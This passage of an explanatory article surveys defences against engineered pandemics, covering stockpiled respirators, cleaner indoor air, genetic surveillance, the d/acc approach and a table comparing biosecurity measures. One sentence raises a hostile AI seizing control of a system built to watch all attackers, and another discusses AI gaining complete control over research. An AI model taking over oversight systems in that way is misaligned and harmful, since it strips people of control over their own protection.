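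#### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie has proposed a four-part plan to keep society running during the worst pandemics until doctors have a treatment. Most of it uses simple technology.

He puts protective equipment first and wants large stockpiles of elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks that might cost $5 to $10 each and last 20 years in storage. A protection factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in about a hundredth of the particles in the air. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks with that factor, their combined protection factor is 10,000, provided the masks also filter exhaled air, which many existing models do not. Healthcare workers dislike these masks because they look frightening, muffle speech and collect condensation inside.

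Wiblin writes in a summary that a mask for everyone in the United States would cost 1% of what the country spends on missile defence, which is about $10 billion a year. This is roughly right if the cost is spread over the masks' 20-year shelf life. At $10 each, masks for about 340 million people would cost $3.4 billion upfront, or $170 million a year, which is 1.7% of the missile defence budget. Snyder-Beattie suggests that philanthropists could buy 30 million masks for essential workers for $150 million to $300 million.

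The second pillar is safer buildings, because people have to take their masks off eventually. Snyder-Beattie favours propylene glycol, which fog machines already vaporise and which he says kills airborne microbes without harming people. Households could also push air through improvised filters to keep contaminated air out. He was still recruiting researchers to test such methods, so it is too early to say how well they would work in ordinary homes.

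The third pillar is early detection, which matters most for a pathogen that spreads for a long time before people fall ill. It relies on broad sequencing, the kind SecureBio's detection team does. The last pillar is medical countermeasures, which Snyder-Beattie regards as the eventual solution. He thinks even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late for a fast-spreading pathogen, and an attacker might design the pathogen to evade it. He is more optimistic about the long run, because a defender needs to find only one molecule that blocks a pathogen, while an attacker has to design a pathogen with no weaknesses.

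The plan is a response to the common claim that biology favours attackers. Attackers often do have the advantage on cost. Snyder-Beattie estimates that after 2001 the United States spent 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on one vaccine stockpile as an attacker might need to spend on a weapon. But pathogens cannot get through walls or good filters, and heat and ultraviolet light destroy them. He therefore thinks a city willing to pay could protect most of its people, even if it could not save the first victims.

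He aimed to put the plan in place in about two and a half years, partly because AI might help people make weapons sooner. Some of its projects had nobody working on them full-time. The plan would also need public cooperation, which governments struggled to get during COVID-19.

#### Developing defences first

Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, an approach he calls d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralisation", "democracy" or "differential". He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, because a hostile AI could take control of a system built to watch every possible attacker. Kokotajlo agrees where armour is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody could wear body armour all the time. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the most powerful systems have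 to be aligned.

This approach also changes the argument about open-weight models. Buterin thinks that if safety depends on many people having good defensive tools, restricting these models becomes riskier, because one developer could then get far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agreed on that point. But neither was discussing biology alone, and an open model that helps people design air filters might also help someone make a pathogen.

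A more basic objection, and the main argument of *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, is that nobody can advance biology without also advancing knowledge that attackers could use. If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, a malicious scientist would benefit even if every AI model refused to help, and governments would have far less time to respond. Only an AI with complete control over research could remove the danger, and many AI safety researchers want to prevent AI from gaining that kind of control. The post therefore argues against rushing to build superintelligence as a solution to pandemics.

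Commenters replied that AI could also speed up risk management, and that developers could steer it towards monitoring and defence. This seems right for the four pillars, because they mainly involve manufacturing, logistics and detection, and progress in those gives an attacker little help. The objection is stronger for vaccines and treatments, because researchers learn how to stop a pathogen partly by learning how it works.

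Zaremba makes a similar case from inside the AI industry. He considers alignment critical but calls it "only one part of the puzzle", because society will also need independent research, public infrastructure, industry coordination and new kinds of expertise. His version of resilience includes some restrictions, meant to make it harder for malicious people to get expertise, equipment and materials.

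Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, notes that AI leaves only years to build defences, and concludes that people must build them alongside AI. The short time is also a reason to slow AI down until the defences are ready. Zaremba does not draw that conclusion, but Buterin does, and he suggests an international treaty on the most advanced computer hardware.

#### What also helps against natural pandemics

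Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, sorted the possible measures in the Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI* into those that would also reduce ordinary disease and those useful only against deliberate release. The table uses his division and adds biosafety. The entries on accidents are partly inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | Natural pandemic | Laboratory accident | Deliberate attack |
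|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators and clean indoor air | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne |
| Broad genetic surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the first infections |
| Broad or fast vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker designs around them |
| Laboratory training, containment and incident reports | No | Yes | Sometimes, by exposing unauthorised work |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Rarely | Yes, if the attacker has to order DNA |
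| AI model safeguards and limits on data | No | Rarely | Yes, if the attacker needs that model or data |

The measures in the first three rows are worth supporting even for someone who doubts that AI will help terrorists or ever act on its own. Newman puts deaths from common respiratory viruses at more than half a million a year, so cleaner air would start saving lives immediately. Resilience has also attracted people from public health. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19, contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues.

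But wide benefits have not been enough to get these defences built. In reply to Buterin, Yudkowsky noted that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next disaster. A stockpile or a ventilation programme needs money from governments and building owners, who have many other uses for it. An AI company can on its own add a filter to its model, which may be why the narrower safeguards came first.
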